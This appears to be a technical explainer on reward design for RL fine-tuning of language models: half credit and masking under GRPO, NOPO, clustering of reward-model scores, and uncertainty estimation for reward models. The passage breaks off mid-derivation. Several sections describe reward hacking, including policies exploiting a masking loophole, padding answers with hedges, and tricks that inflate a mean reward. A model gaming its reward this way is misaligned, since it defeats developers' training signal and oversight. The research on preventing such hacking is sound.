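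Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal may not follow the same pattern as the lost capitals. As a first step in studying this, Yue and Vance had two untrained models respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, and two judges scored the responses. No category's rejection rate for harmless answers was more than 10 points above the median. Yue and Vance had expected the rejections to be concentrated in certain categories, so they did not go on to train a policy. Rejections spread this evenly might make a policy more reluctant in general, as the faulty answer key did, without removing any one topic.

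## Can a doubtful response get half credit or be left out?

Half credit is meant to avoid guessing, but under GRPO a reward of 0.5 is neutral only if the other responses in the group average 0.5. Leaving the doubtful response out avoids this problem, though it also lets the policy escape penalties by producing responses that are hard to judge.

### Half credit favours doubt on hard prompts

Suppose a pipeline samples eight responses and gives 0.5 to the only doubtful one. If one of the others is right and six are wrong, the group mean is 0.19, and the doubtful response is 0.31 above it. If six are right and one is wrong, the mean is 0.81, and the doubtful response is 0.31 below it. The standard deviation is 0.35 in both groups, so dividing by it gives the doubtful response an advantage of +0.90 in the first group and −0.90 in the second.

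If n of the other seven responses are right, the doubtful response's reward minus the mean is (3.5 − n) / 8. Half credit therefore makes doubtful responses more likely on prompts the policy usually fails and less likely on prompts it usually solves. On a hard programming problem, for example, a program that times out would get more reward than one that runs and gives the wrong output. Giving "I don't know" a reward of 0.5 creates the same incentive, but developers may want a model to abstain on hard questions, while they hardly ever want it to write programs that time out.

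A neutral reward exists, but it changes from group to group. If the pipeline gives the doubtful response the average reward of the other seven, n/7, its advantage is zero. This is almost the same as leaving the response out, except that the extra response at the mean makes the standard deviation about 6% smaller, which slightly enlarges the other advantages.

### Leaving a response out

Leaving a response out is called masking. A pipeline can mask a response in two ways, with different effects. Suppose that one of eight responses is right, three are wrong, and four hit the length limit before giving an answer. If the pipeline removes those four before it calculates the mean reward, the mean is 0.25. The right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so the finished responses get no net push.

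The pipeline could instead score the four as 0, calculate the mean, and then cancel only their updates. The mean is then 0.125, so the right answer gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. These add up to +0.5, so the update still favours finishing.

The first version has a loophole. On a prompt where the policy would probably fail, a finished attempt is likely to be penalised, while one that the pipeline can't score isn't. To see when this matters, suppose a policy has one adjustable parameter for each of three kinds of response: right, wrong and unscorable. The average update raises the first parameter, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the third alone. But the three probabilities must add up to 1, so the unscorable share still changes. It grows while wrong answers are more common than right ones, and shrinks once right answers are more common.

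The drift is therefore in the same direction as with half credit, but weaker, and it reverses if the policy learns to solve the prompt. A real model might drift further because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of rambling on one could spread to others.

### Responses that hit the length limit

Most of the evidence on missing verdicts comes from responses that reach the length limit. Pipelines usually reject them. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward of zero as the standard treatment for them in GRPO, and uses it in its runs with the NeMo RL training library. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University built on the verl library, also penalised cut-off responses at first. It argues that this adds noise, because sound reasoning can be penalised just for being long.

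*DAPO* masked these responses instead, and a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%. The contest has 30 problems, so the gain is about two problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each. *DAPO* later added a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit, so a correct response that ends halfway through that stretch earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The score then rose from 38% to 41%. *DAPO* introduced its techniques one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the order.

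*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested masking at different length limits with 8-billion-parameter models. Masking helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens but very little with 20,000. At the higher limit, many of the cut-off responses were repeating themselves or could not stop, so rejecting them was mostly correct. At the lower limit, more of them were still reasoning sensibly. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which rejection does more harm if good responses are often doubtful.

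However, *DAPO*'s gain came with a limit of 20,480 tokens, so a developer can't choose based on the length of the limit alone. It would be better to read a sample of the cut-off responses and estimate how many were on the way to a right answer.

Zavidnyi and colleagues compared four treatments. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with an 8,000-token limit, then tested it on 60 AIME problems with that limit and with a much longer one.

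| Treatment of cut-off responses in training | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens | Accuracy with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Zero reward | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Masked | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Graded length penalty | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Forced to give an answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |

The untrained model did badly at the short limit because it ran out of tokens on 95% of its attempts. Training with zero reward taught it to finish in time, but it then stopped benefiting from a longer limit. In the main experiments, which repeated this training with three random seeds, the model used an average of about 6,200 tokens when allowed 64,000, compared with 27,300 before training.

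Masking hardly helped with this. At the long limit, it scored 3 points higher than zero reward, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. At the short limit, it scored 12 points lower. This seems to conflict with the benefit that *Part I* found at 8,000 tokens. One possible reason is that Qwen3.5-4B ran past the limit so often that masking discarded much of its training data.

Masking removes the penalty for a long response, but only finished responses can earn a reward, so training still reinforces shorter ones. This may not fully explain the loss in accuracy. When Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, its accuracy at the long limit was 83.0%. It was 40.4% when they instead used longer solutions, cut at about 4,000 tokens and made to end with an answer. The damage came from artificially shortening the solutions,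 not from training on short ones.

The last row of the table shows an attempt to obtain the missing verdict. Whenever a response reached the limit in training, the pipeline ended the reasoning and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer. This preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy at the long limit but did not teach it to finish within the short one, probably because it no longer had to. None of the treatments did well at both limits, and each comparison rests on a single training run. Developers have good reason to reject cut-off responses if they will deploy the model with the training limit, but not if they plan to give it more room.

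Rejection can also leave the policy with few prompts to learn from. *DLER* (2025), which trained models to give shorter answers, found that on a substantial fraction of prompts all 16 responses scored zero, mostly because they were all too long. Easy prompts then dominated training, and in one run the responses settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. To counter this, *DLER* discarded prompts on which every response got the same reward and sampled new ones.

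### Do policies use the loophole?

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from models trained to write code. The more cut-off responses the researchers masked, the faster the policy's responses lengthened and the closer they came to the length limit. Masking 30% of the cut-off responses lengthened responses about as much as masking them all. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then declined.

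The loophole would produce this growth, but the growth doesn't prove that the policy is avoiding penalties. Masking also stops penalising useful long responses, so we would expect some growth either way. *Part I* reports that without masking, a growing share of an instruction-tuned model's cut-off responses were repetitive and never ended, and that masking reduced this share. That result is some evidence against the loophole, but the two findings are compatible, since the share can fall just because more sound responses reach the limit.

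*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* also tested a more selective rule, which masked a cut-off response only if the response did not repeat itself and its answer was not known to be wrong, among other conditions. Training was more stable and final performance was higher than with full masking or no masking. The rule narrows the loophole because repetitive cut-off responses are still penalized.

### Leaving out the passes

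With some checkers, the doubtful responses are the ones that pass. A failed software test shows that a program has a bug, but a pass may only mean that the tests missed a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method for such checkers, called NOPO. It makes failed responses less likely and treats passing responses as unlabelled, so it never directly reinforces them.

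For each failed response, let m be the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is

loss = (2 / k) × log(1 + e^(k × m))

where k is a constant that Xu and colleagues set to 0.1. The slope of this loss with respect to m is 2σ(k × m), with σ again the logistic function. At the start of training m is 0 and the slope is 1, so the update pushes the response's probability down. When m reaches −50, the slope is only 0.013 and the pushing has almost stopped. A long response gets there quickly. If it has 5,000 tokens, each token's probability only needs to fall by about 1%.

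Penalising a failed response makes it less likely but gives the policy no example of what to write instead. If all 16 responses in a group fail, penalising them may just shift probability to other wrong answers, which the next update then has to penalise too. NOPO therefore multiplies each group's loss by the share of its responses that passed, so a group with no passes causes no update.

A passing response serves only as evidence that the policy can produce something the checker doesn't reject. The weight also limits how much a mostly failing group can influence training. In a group of 16, eight failures have a total weight of 8 × 8/16 = 4, and fifteen failures have a total weight of 15 × 1/16, or about 0.9. Without the weight, the group with fifteen failures would count nearly twice as much as the one with eight.

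Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with three kinds of incomplete check. For programming, they used the few public tests that come with each problem. For logic puzzles, they checked the format and basic constraints but not the clues. For mathematics, the model being trained also served as the judge. They told it to look for specific errors and to pass a solution if a suspected error was ambiguous.

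They used complete tests or answer keys only for evaluation. The last two columns show how often the smaller model got at least one of 16 attempts right.

| Benchmark | Passing answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the check caught | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 20.7% | 91.3% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 24.0% | 89.2% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| TACO (programming) | 64.5% | 87.9% | 15.9% | 19.5% |
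| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 73.0% | 34.8% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 46.3% | 12.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Across both models, 20% to 78% of passing answers were wrong. NOPO beat GRPO by 3 to 7 points in programming and logic. The two were about equal in mathematics, where the larger model did slightly worse with NOPO. The judge caught so few wrong answers in mathematics that NOPO had little to learn from.

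NOPO's advantage depends on allowing many attempts. On CodeContests, the smaller model's first attempt was right 37.2% of the time after GRPO, 26.9% after NOPO and 25.0% before training. With 512 attempts, at least one was right 48.5% of the time after GRPO, 67.0% after NOPO and 51.1% before training. GRPO made the policy concentrate on solutions it could already find, while NOPO kept it trying different ones. But someone has to pick the right solution out of 16 or 512, which takes a better checker than the one used in training. For a user who sees a single answer, GRPO gave the better model here, even though it reinforced wrong answers.

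The main comparison also trained and tested on the same problems. This matters less because NOPO still did better on programming problems from other benchmarks. After training on CodeContests, the average with 16 attempts was 29.5% for NOPO and 23.3% for GRPO. However, training mostly on failures can be unstable, and Xu and colleagues kept the last checkpoint from before the policy's outputs became too random.

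A less drastic option, w-Reinforce, keeps the passing responses but counts them a tenth as much as failing ones. It came second on average with both models, 2 to 3 points behind NOPO, so much of the benefit seems to come from weighting failures more heavily than passes rather than from ignoring passes.

### Merging scores that are too close to call

Reward models rarely give two responses the same score, so even equally good responses get different rewards. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models* and measure it as the probability that two equally good responses get scores further apart than a chosen tolerance. Letting annotators record ties might reduce the problem, but the paper's method works on existing reward models.

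Their example is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave these scores to five of the winners and two players who did not win.

| Answer | Won in 2019? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
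| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Suppose the policy's four answers in one group are Djokovic, Hsieh, Cabal and Farah. All four are correct, so a verifier would give them equal rewards and cause no update. With these scores, GRPO gives Djokovic an advantage of +1.41 and Farah −1.20, and the policy learns to prefer one correct answer to another. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because the advantages would be the same even if the scores were a thousand times closer together.

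A reward model can be oversensitive even if it always ranks better responses above worse ones. Viswanathan and colleagues show this with a model in which a response's score is its true quality level plus an error of up to half a level in either direction. A worse response then can't outscore a better one, but two responses at the same level almost never get equal scores.

Treating scores within some tolerance as ties only partly solves this, because it also hides some real differences. At the best tolerance, two thirds of a level, this method correctly classifies 89% of equal pairs and 78% of pairs that are one level apart. A threshold halfway between two levels would classify both kinds of pair correctly every time, but only if the developer knows where the levels are.

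Their practical method estimates the levels separately for each group of responses. It scores every response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units, a technique called dropout, and uses the spread of the scores as an estimate of uncertainty. It then calculates the probability that two responses' scores are really within a tolerance T of each other:

P(within T) = Φ((T − d) / s) − Φ((−T − d) / s)

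Here d is the difference between the two scores, s is the square root of the sum of their variances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Skywork V1, T is 10, and the method puts responses in one cluster only if this probability is above 80% for every pair. The lowest cluster gets the lowest whole number as its reward, the next gets one more, and so on.

If each Wimbledon score had a standard deviation of 2 (an assumed figure), Djokovic and Hsieh would have an 86% probability of being within 10 points of each other, so they would share a cluster with Strýcová. The other four answers would form a second cluster. Clustering removes the preference for Djokovic over Hsieh, but it gives Cabal and Farah the same reward as the two wrong answers. Before clustering, Cabal scored higher than both wrong answers.

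Oddly, the formula also makes two scores less likely to merge when they are more uncertain. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 2, the probability for Djokovic and Hsieh drops to 66%, and the method keeps their scores separate. Two scores more than T apart can never reach 80%, however uncertain they are. The fixed tolerance therefore mostly determines which scores merge, which may be why Viswanathan and colleagues found no improvement from using more dropout samples.

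On a set of prompts with several right answers, clustering made all four reward models tested less oversensitive, but how much it weakened their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones varied widely. For Skywork V1, the share of equal pairs treated as equal rose from 42.4% to 52.5%, while the share of right answers scored clearly above wrong ones fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. For GRM, the first share rose from 41.4% to 78.5%, and the second fell from 97.0% to 82.6%.

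They then tested whether clustering prevents reward hacking. They trained a reward model on a dataset in which 80% of the comparisons favoured following instructions correctly and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and got worse at the task. A policy trained on the clustered scores hedged less and kept its performance, presumably because a few extra hedges were not enough to move a response into a higher cluster.

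The results with ordinary reward models are positive but noisy. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models and two KL penalties and tested it on three benchmarks, with three runs for each setting. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they count the other 14 as level. One of these 14 is a fall from 51.6% to 33.4% on a mathematics benchmark, which counts as level only because one of the three runs failed badly and made the spread very large. Some gains only reversed losses caused by training on raw scores. GRM's raw scores lowered the policy's result on the same benchmark from 47.2% to 39.5%, and with clustering it was 45.9%.

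Merging also erases real but small differences. If every response in a group falls into one cluster, the policy learns nothing from that group, even if one response explains the answer slightly better. This is likely to happen more often as the policy improves, because the differences between its responses get smaller. Three successive improvements of 4 points each would add up to a clear gain, but with a tolerance of 10, none would earn a reward alone. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach. Merging is therefore easier to justify when small differences in the reward model's scores mostly reflect style or chance rather than quality.

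## Can a reward model report how unsure it is?

Viswanathan and colleagues' clustering method needed an uncertainty estimate for each score, which an ordinary reward model doesn't supply. Two nearly equal scores can mean that the responses are equally good or that the model can't reliably rank them.

A large gap between scores can also be misleading. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a brief, practical tip. A reward model gives 8 to a short, useful answer and 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. The mean score in the group of four answers is 9, so GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 12-point gap would mean near certainty that annotators prefer the long answer, and the scores don't show that the reward model was trained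 on little text like it.

Researchers have several ways to attach an uncertainty to a score.

| Method | Output | Cost | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Mean and spread of several models' scores | A training run and a scoring pass per model; far less if the models share most layers | Mainly epistemic |
| Dropout at inference | Mean and spread of one model's scores under random changes | One model, scored repeatedly | Roughly epistemic |
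| Bayesian last layer | Score and standard deviation | One pass and a small calculation | Epistemic, for the last layer only |
| Predicted mean and variance | Mean and variance | One pass | Mainly aleatoric |
| Quantile regression | Several points of the reward's distribution | One pass, but training needs numerical ratings | Mainly aleatoric |
| Conformal interval | A range around the score | Held-out ratings, no retraining | Total error, not separated by cause |

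### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. Its score is the mean of the members' scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation. Suppose five members score a familiar response 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and score the Welsh contract clause −1, 0.5, 2, 3.5 and 5. Both means are 2, but the standard deviation is 0.07 for the familiar response and 2.4 for the clause.

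This only works if the ensemble members differ. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy its own randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network. For each copy, every comparison was equally likely to count double or not at all, so each copy learned from a different random subset of about half the data.

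Pan and colleagues consider full ensembles too computationally demanding to run during policy training. A design that needs less compute shares one language model among several small output layers, or heads. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten heads, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, on a 2-billion-parameter model. A single pass produces all ten scores. The heads gave different scores to the same responses even though they had been trained on the same data.

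In a Bradley-Terry ensemble, only the differences between a model's scores are meaningful, so two members could agree on every comparison even though one scores every response 5 points higher. The spread between their scores would then wrongly suggest that they disagree. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls each member's scores towards zero, and says developers often overlook this step.

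Dropout, which Viswanathan and colleagues used, needs only one model. However, the spread of the scores depends partly on how many units are switched off. Switching off more generally widens it, even though what the model has learned hasn't changed.

### A Bayesian last layer

A reward model's last layer usually multiplies a list of features z, computed by the layers below, by a list of weights. Ordinary training finds one best set of weights. A Bayesian last layer also estimates how far the weights could move and still fit the data. The usual method, the Laplace approximation, fits a normal distribution around the best weights, and its width depends on how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away. The uncertainty of a score is then

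u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* uses, the matrix H is

H = λI + sum over comparisons of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the weights are assumed to be near zero before training.

Suppose there are only two features, λ is 1, and the data consist of 99 comparisons in which the responses differ by 1 on the first feature and not at all on the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with one unit of the first feature has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, while a response with one unit of the second has an uncertainty of 1, because the model had no comparisons from which to learn how much the second feature matters.

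This version of H doesn't depend on which response won, so annotator disagreement doesn't affect it. The full version gives more weight to comparisons where the model gives the two responses similar scores, but *RewardUQ* omits those weights to save computation.

Hahami and colleagues report that the method requires one pass through the model plus one vector-matrix multiplication. Developers can also add it to a finished reward model, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) did with an output layer of about 512 parameters. However, the calculation doesn't account for errors in the features. If the lower layers give meaningless text the same features as a good answer, the calculated uncertainty will be low.

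### Predicting a mean and a variance

A reward model can output a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single score. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* trains both from ordinary comparisons. It treats each reward as a draw from a normal distribution and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over many draws.

In one test, uncertainty rose as the share of deliberately reversed training labels approached one half, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preference. The estimate therefore measures how consistent the labels are, not whether they are right. In a second test, average uncertainty was 0.031 on familiar conversations and between 0.046 and 0.065 on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese data. This is encouraging, but the training loss does not require the predicted spread to grow on unfamiliar text.

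The method calculates these uncertainties from how much a response's reward distribution overlaps, on average, with those of other responses. It doesn't use the predicted standard deviation alone because a standard deviation of 10 is large if other responses score within a point or two, but negligible if they score thousands of points away. A drawback is that if three responses have means of −1, 0 and 1 and equal standard deviations, the middle one counts as the most uncertain because it overlaps most with the others. A response with an extreme score, such as the long answer in Pan and colleagues' example, can look certain merely because few others score near it.

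### Why comparisons don't fix the variance

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone can't determine the variance in a closely related model. Each response has a mean r and a standard deviation s, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 92% of the time. If the means are 20 and 0 and both standard deviations are 10, A still wins 92% of the time. No number of comparisons can tell these cases apart. The multiplying factor could even differ between prompts, since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

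Fang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both a mean and a standard deviation, using comparisons alone. The two predictions were strongly correlated, so the standard deviation added little information beyond the mean. The model performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Their solution is to add labels that state whether a single response clears each of two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals the probabilities of clearing the lower and upper thresholds. Then

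s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

With thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that clears the lower one with probability 84% and the upper one with probability 50% has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s is 2 and r is 1. A second response that clears the lower threshold with probability 98% and the upper one with probability 50% has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so s is 1 and r is 1. The two responses have the same average quality, but opinions of the second vary half as much.

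Preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues scored the responses with another reward model or a judge and set the thresholds from the distribution of those scores. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons for evaluating reward models. Accuracy was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model without anchors, and 80.4% with anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%.

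The gain on RewardBench doesn't show that the variance is right. The other models weren't trained on the anchor labels, so the anchored model may have improved by learning from a stronger scorer. The proof also assumes that the threshold labels reflect the same range of opinions as the comparisons, but a single external scorer gives only one judgement per response. The learned variance may therefore partly reflect how hard that scorer is to predict.

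### Quantiles and conformal intervals

Quantile regression doesn't assume that rewards follow a normal distribution. The model predicts several values, for example those that the reward should fall below 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is

τ × (observed − predicted) if the prediction is too low

(1 − τ) × (predicted − observed) if it is too high

At τ = 0.9, predicting one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and predicting one point too high adds 0.1. Training therefore raises the prediction until only about 10% of observed rewards lie above it. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) used this method to train reward models to predict a distribution instead of a single score. In Pan and colleagues' version, the median is the score, and the distance between outer quantiles indicates the uncertainty. The loss needs an observed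 number for each response, such as a rating from 1 to 5, so a dataset of plain comparisons isn't enough.

Learned quantiles can be wrong, and conformal prediction corrects for this with held-out data, without retraining the scorer. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges of images and text, describes the simplest version. The developer measures the scorer's errors against known ratings on a held-out calibration set and finds an error size that most cases stay within. With 99 calibration responses and a target of 90% coverage, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8, a new response scored 3.5 gets the interval from 2.7 to 4.3.

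This gives every response an interval of the same width, so the width can't show which scores are doubtful. The paper also describes calculating a separate width for each type of task. Pan and colleagues use the predicted quantiles to vary the width from response to response.

The standard guarantee is that the interval contains the observed rating at least 90% of the time on average. This would still be true if the interval contained the rating 98% of the time for the easiest 80% of responses and only 58% for the rest. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual responses, but it holds only as the calibration set grows without limit and the predicted quantiles approach the true ones.

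Both guarantees may fail during policy training, because they assume that the calibration responses and the new ones come from the same distribution, and training keeps changing the policy's responses. An interval calibrated on old responses can therefore become too narrow without any sign of it in the output.

### What calibration measures

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predictions come true. Among comparisons where it gives the favoured response a 70% chance of being chosen, annotators should choose that response 70% of the time.

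Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by probability, find the gap between the average probability and the fraction of correct predictions in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% on 100 comparisons and is right on 75 of them, and gives 60% on another 100 and is right on 60. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.075.

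Developers can often fix this error without a new model. *WildReward* (2026) converts the score gap into a probability with

confidence = σ(a × gap + b)

and fits a and b on half of a test set. On the other half, the calibration error was below 3%. But every pair with the same gap still gets the same confidence, so the correction can't separate equal quality from ignorance.

Training can also improve calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict probabilities over ordered quality levels. Its best version had a calibration error of 5.2% on RewardBench, compared with 26.7% for the baseline.

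A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. A model that gives every comparison a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if the order of the responses is random, but it can't rank anything.

### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ* compared four methods under the same conditions: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters (small sets of weights added to a shared model's layers), 20 dropout masks, and a Bayesian last layer. The dropout version used the scores implied by a model trained with DPO.

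Each method gave a score r and an uncertainty u, from which the researchers formed an interval of r ± βu, with β chosen for the method. They called a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses didn't overlap. Their ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

ranking score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions. CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. α sets how much accuracy counts relative to how well the model's confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The table applies the formula to three invented models, each correct on 80 of 100 comparisons.

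| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score at α = 0.2 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful on some pairs | 50 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Always confident | 80 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Never confident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking depends on how much a developer values being warned about doubtful predictions. The model that flags some of them ranks first at α = 0.2, the value *RewardUQ* used, but the model that never flags any ranks first at α = 1.

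The researchers trained their models on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. They started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA and dropout methods took too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters.

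No method was best in every setting, and the starting model and its size mattered most. The small heads and the Bayesian layer, which leave the lower layers unchanged, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which can adapt the features. The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings but scored below the small heads on the 62,000-comparison dataset. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

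Most earlier work started from general models, so *RewardUQ* concludes that much of it could have improved its estimates by starting from a reward model. With the Bayesian layer, however, the reported uncertainty then leaves out errors that the starting model learned from its 26 million comparisons, because the layer's formula includes only the comparisons used to train the layer itself.

The methods differed less in calibration. In the detailed comparison of two Qwen3 models, every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1. The error of the interval bounds was below 0.01, but a bound adds to this error only when the true frequency lies beyond it, so very wide intervals also score well.

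*RewardUQ* didn't train any policies, because the details of reinforcement learning would have made it hard to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Its results therefore apply to fixed test responses and don't show which method would give a warning when a policy starts writing responses that exploit the reward model.

### When every model makes the same mistake

An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members differ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) expresses this by splitting each judge's error into a shared part and an individual part:

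error of judge j = c + u_j

The shared error c shifts every judge's score equally, so it doesn't affect the spread. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 2 and each of five judges has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judges' scores typically differ by about 0.5, while their average is typically wrong by about 2. Adding judges reduces only the part of the average's error that comes from the independent errors.

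Reward models in an ensemble can share errors if they are trained on the same data. If annotators favoured long answers, every model can learn to overrate length. The models may also inherit errors from pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) selected the response that one reward model ranked highest and had others score it. Models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, relative to models from other pretraining runs. Ensemble members have even more in common when they are heads on a single language model.

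Judges trained from the same model can make correlated errors even when their later training uses different random seeds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) trained two judges from the same 7-billion-parameter model with different seeds and found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Of 319 RewardBench comparisons that most of the study's judges got wrong, 47% had a correct majority once a single cluster of correlated judges was removed.

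Training ensemble members to disagree can make each one less accurate. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for making different predictions about text, which made their spread 2.3 to 2.7 times as large. But the loss of accuracy cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit the ensemble would have gained from the added spread. These were ordinary language models, so reward models may behave differently.

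High disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but low disagreement doesn't show that the score is right. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out, finding a shared error takes either an assumption about how the errors arise or evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a test result or a grade from a more reliable judge.

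## How is uncertainty turned into a reward?

Ensembles and Bayesian layers provide a range of possible scores for a response, but the training algorithm can use only one number. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The developer has to decide how much the two low scores should count.

### Three rules for combining scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three rules. The first uses the mean score, which is 1.2 here. The second uses the lowest score, −2. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

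reward = mean − λ × variance

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) calculates the variance as the average squared distance from the mean. In this example, the variance is 2.56. The reward is 0.94 when λ is 0.1 and −1.36 when λ is 1.

The mean ignores the disagreement, since ten models that all gave 1.2 would produce the same reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which studied robots that are unsure what their designers want, points out that maximising expected reward over many possible reward functions is the same as maximising the mean of those functions. The policy can also exploit the mean, because if one of ten models overrates a trick by 20 points, the trick's average reward still rises by 2.

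Using the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. But a single mistaken low score then determines the reward. The rule is also sensitive to constant offsets between models, because a model that scores everything lower than the others will usually determine the reward by itself.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) shows how large this problem can be. Ten reward models trained under identical conditions scored responses from four parts of RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. The median variance between models ranged from 3.81 to 5.14 for the preferred responses. The mean variance was only 0.09 to 2.37 for the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, where constant offsets cancel. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*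 (2026) applies the lowest-score rule in DPO after adjusting each model's reward by a baseline calculated from other responses to the same prompt.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* subtracts a penalty proportional to its overlap-based uncertainty measure rather than to a variance. During training, the method compares each response with recently scored ones, so the penalty for the same response can change as the policy changes.

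### An adversary that pays to lower the reward

Hahami and colleagues derive one formula that links the three rules. They start with a distribution p of possible rewards for a response. In the example, p gives 2 a probability of 80% and −2 a probability of 20%. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution, Q, to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a cost proportional to the KL divergence between them:

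effective reward = minimum over Q of [ E_Q(r) + β × KL(Q ‖ p) ]

If there were no cost, the adversary would put all the probability on −2. To find the best Q when there is a cost, set the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, with a constant c that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

r + β(log Q(r) + 1) − β log p(r) − c = 0

Solving for Q gives

Q(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β) / E_p[e^(−r/β)]

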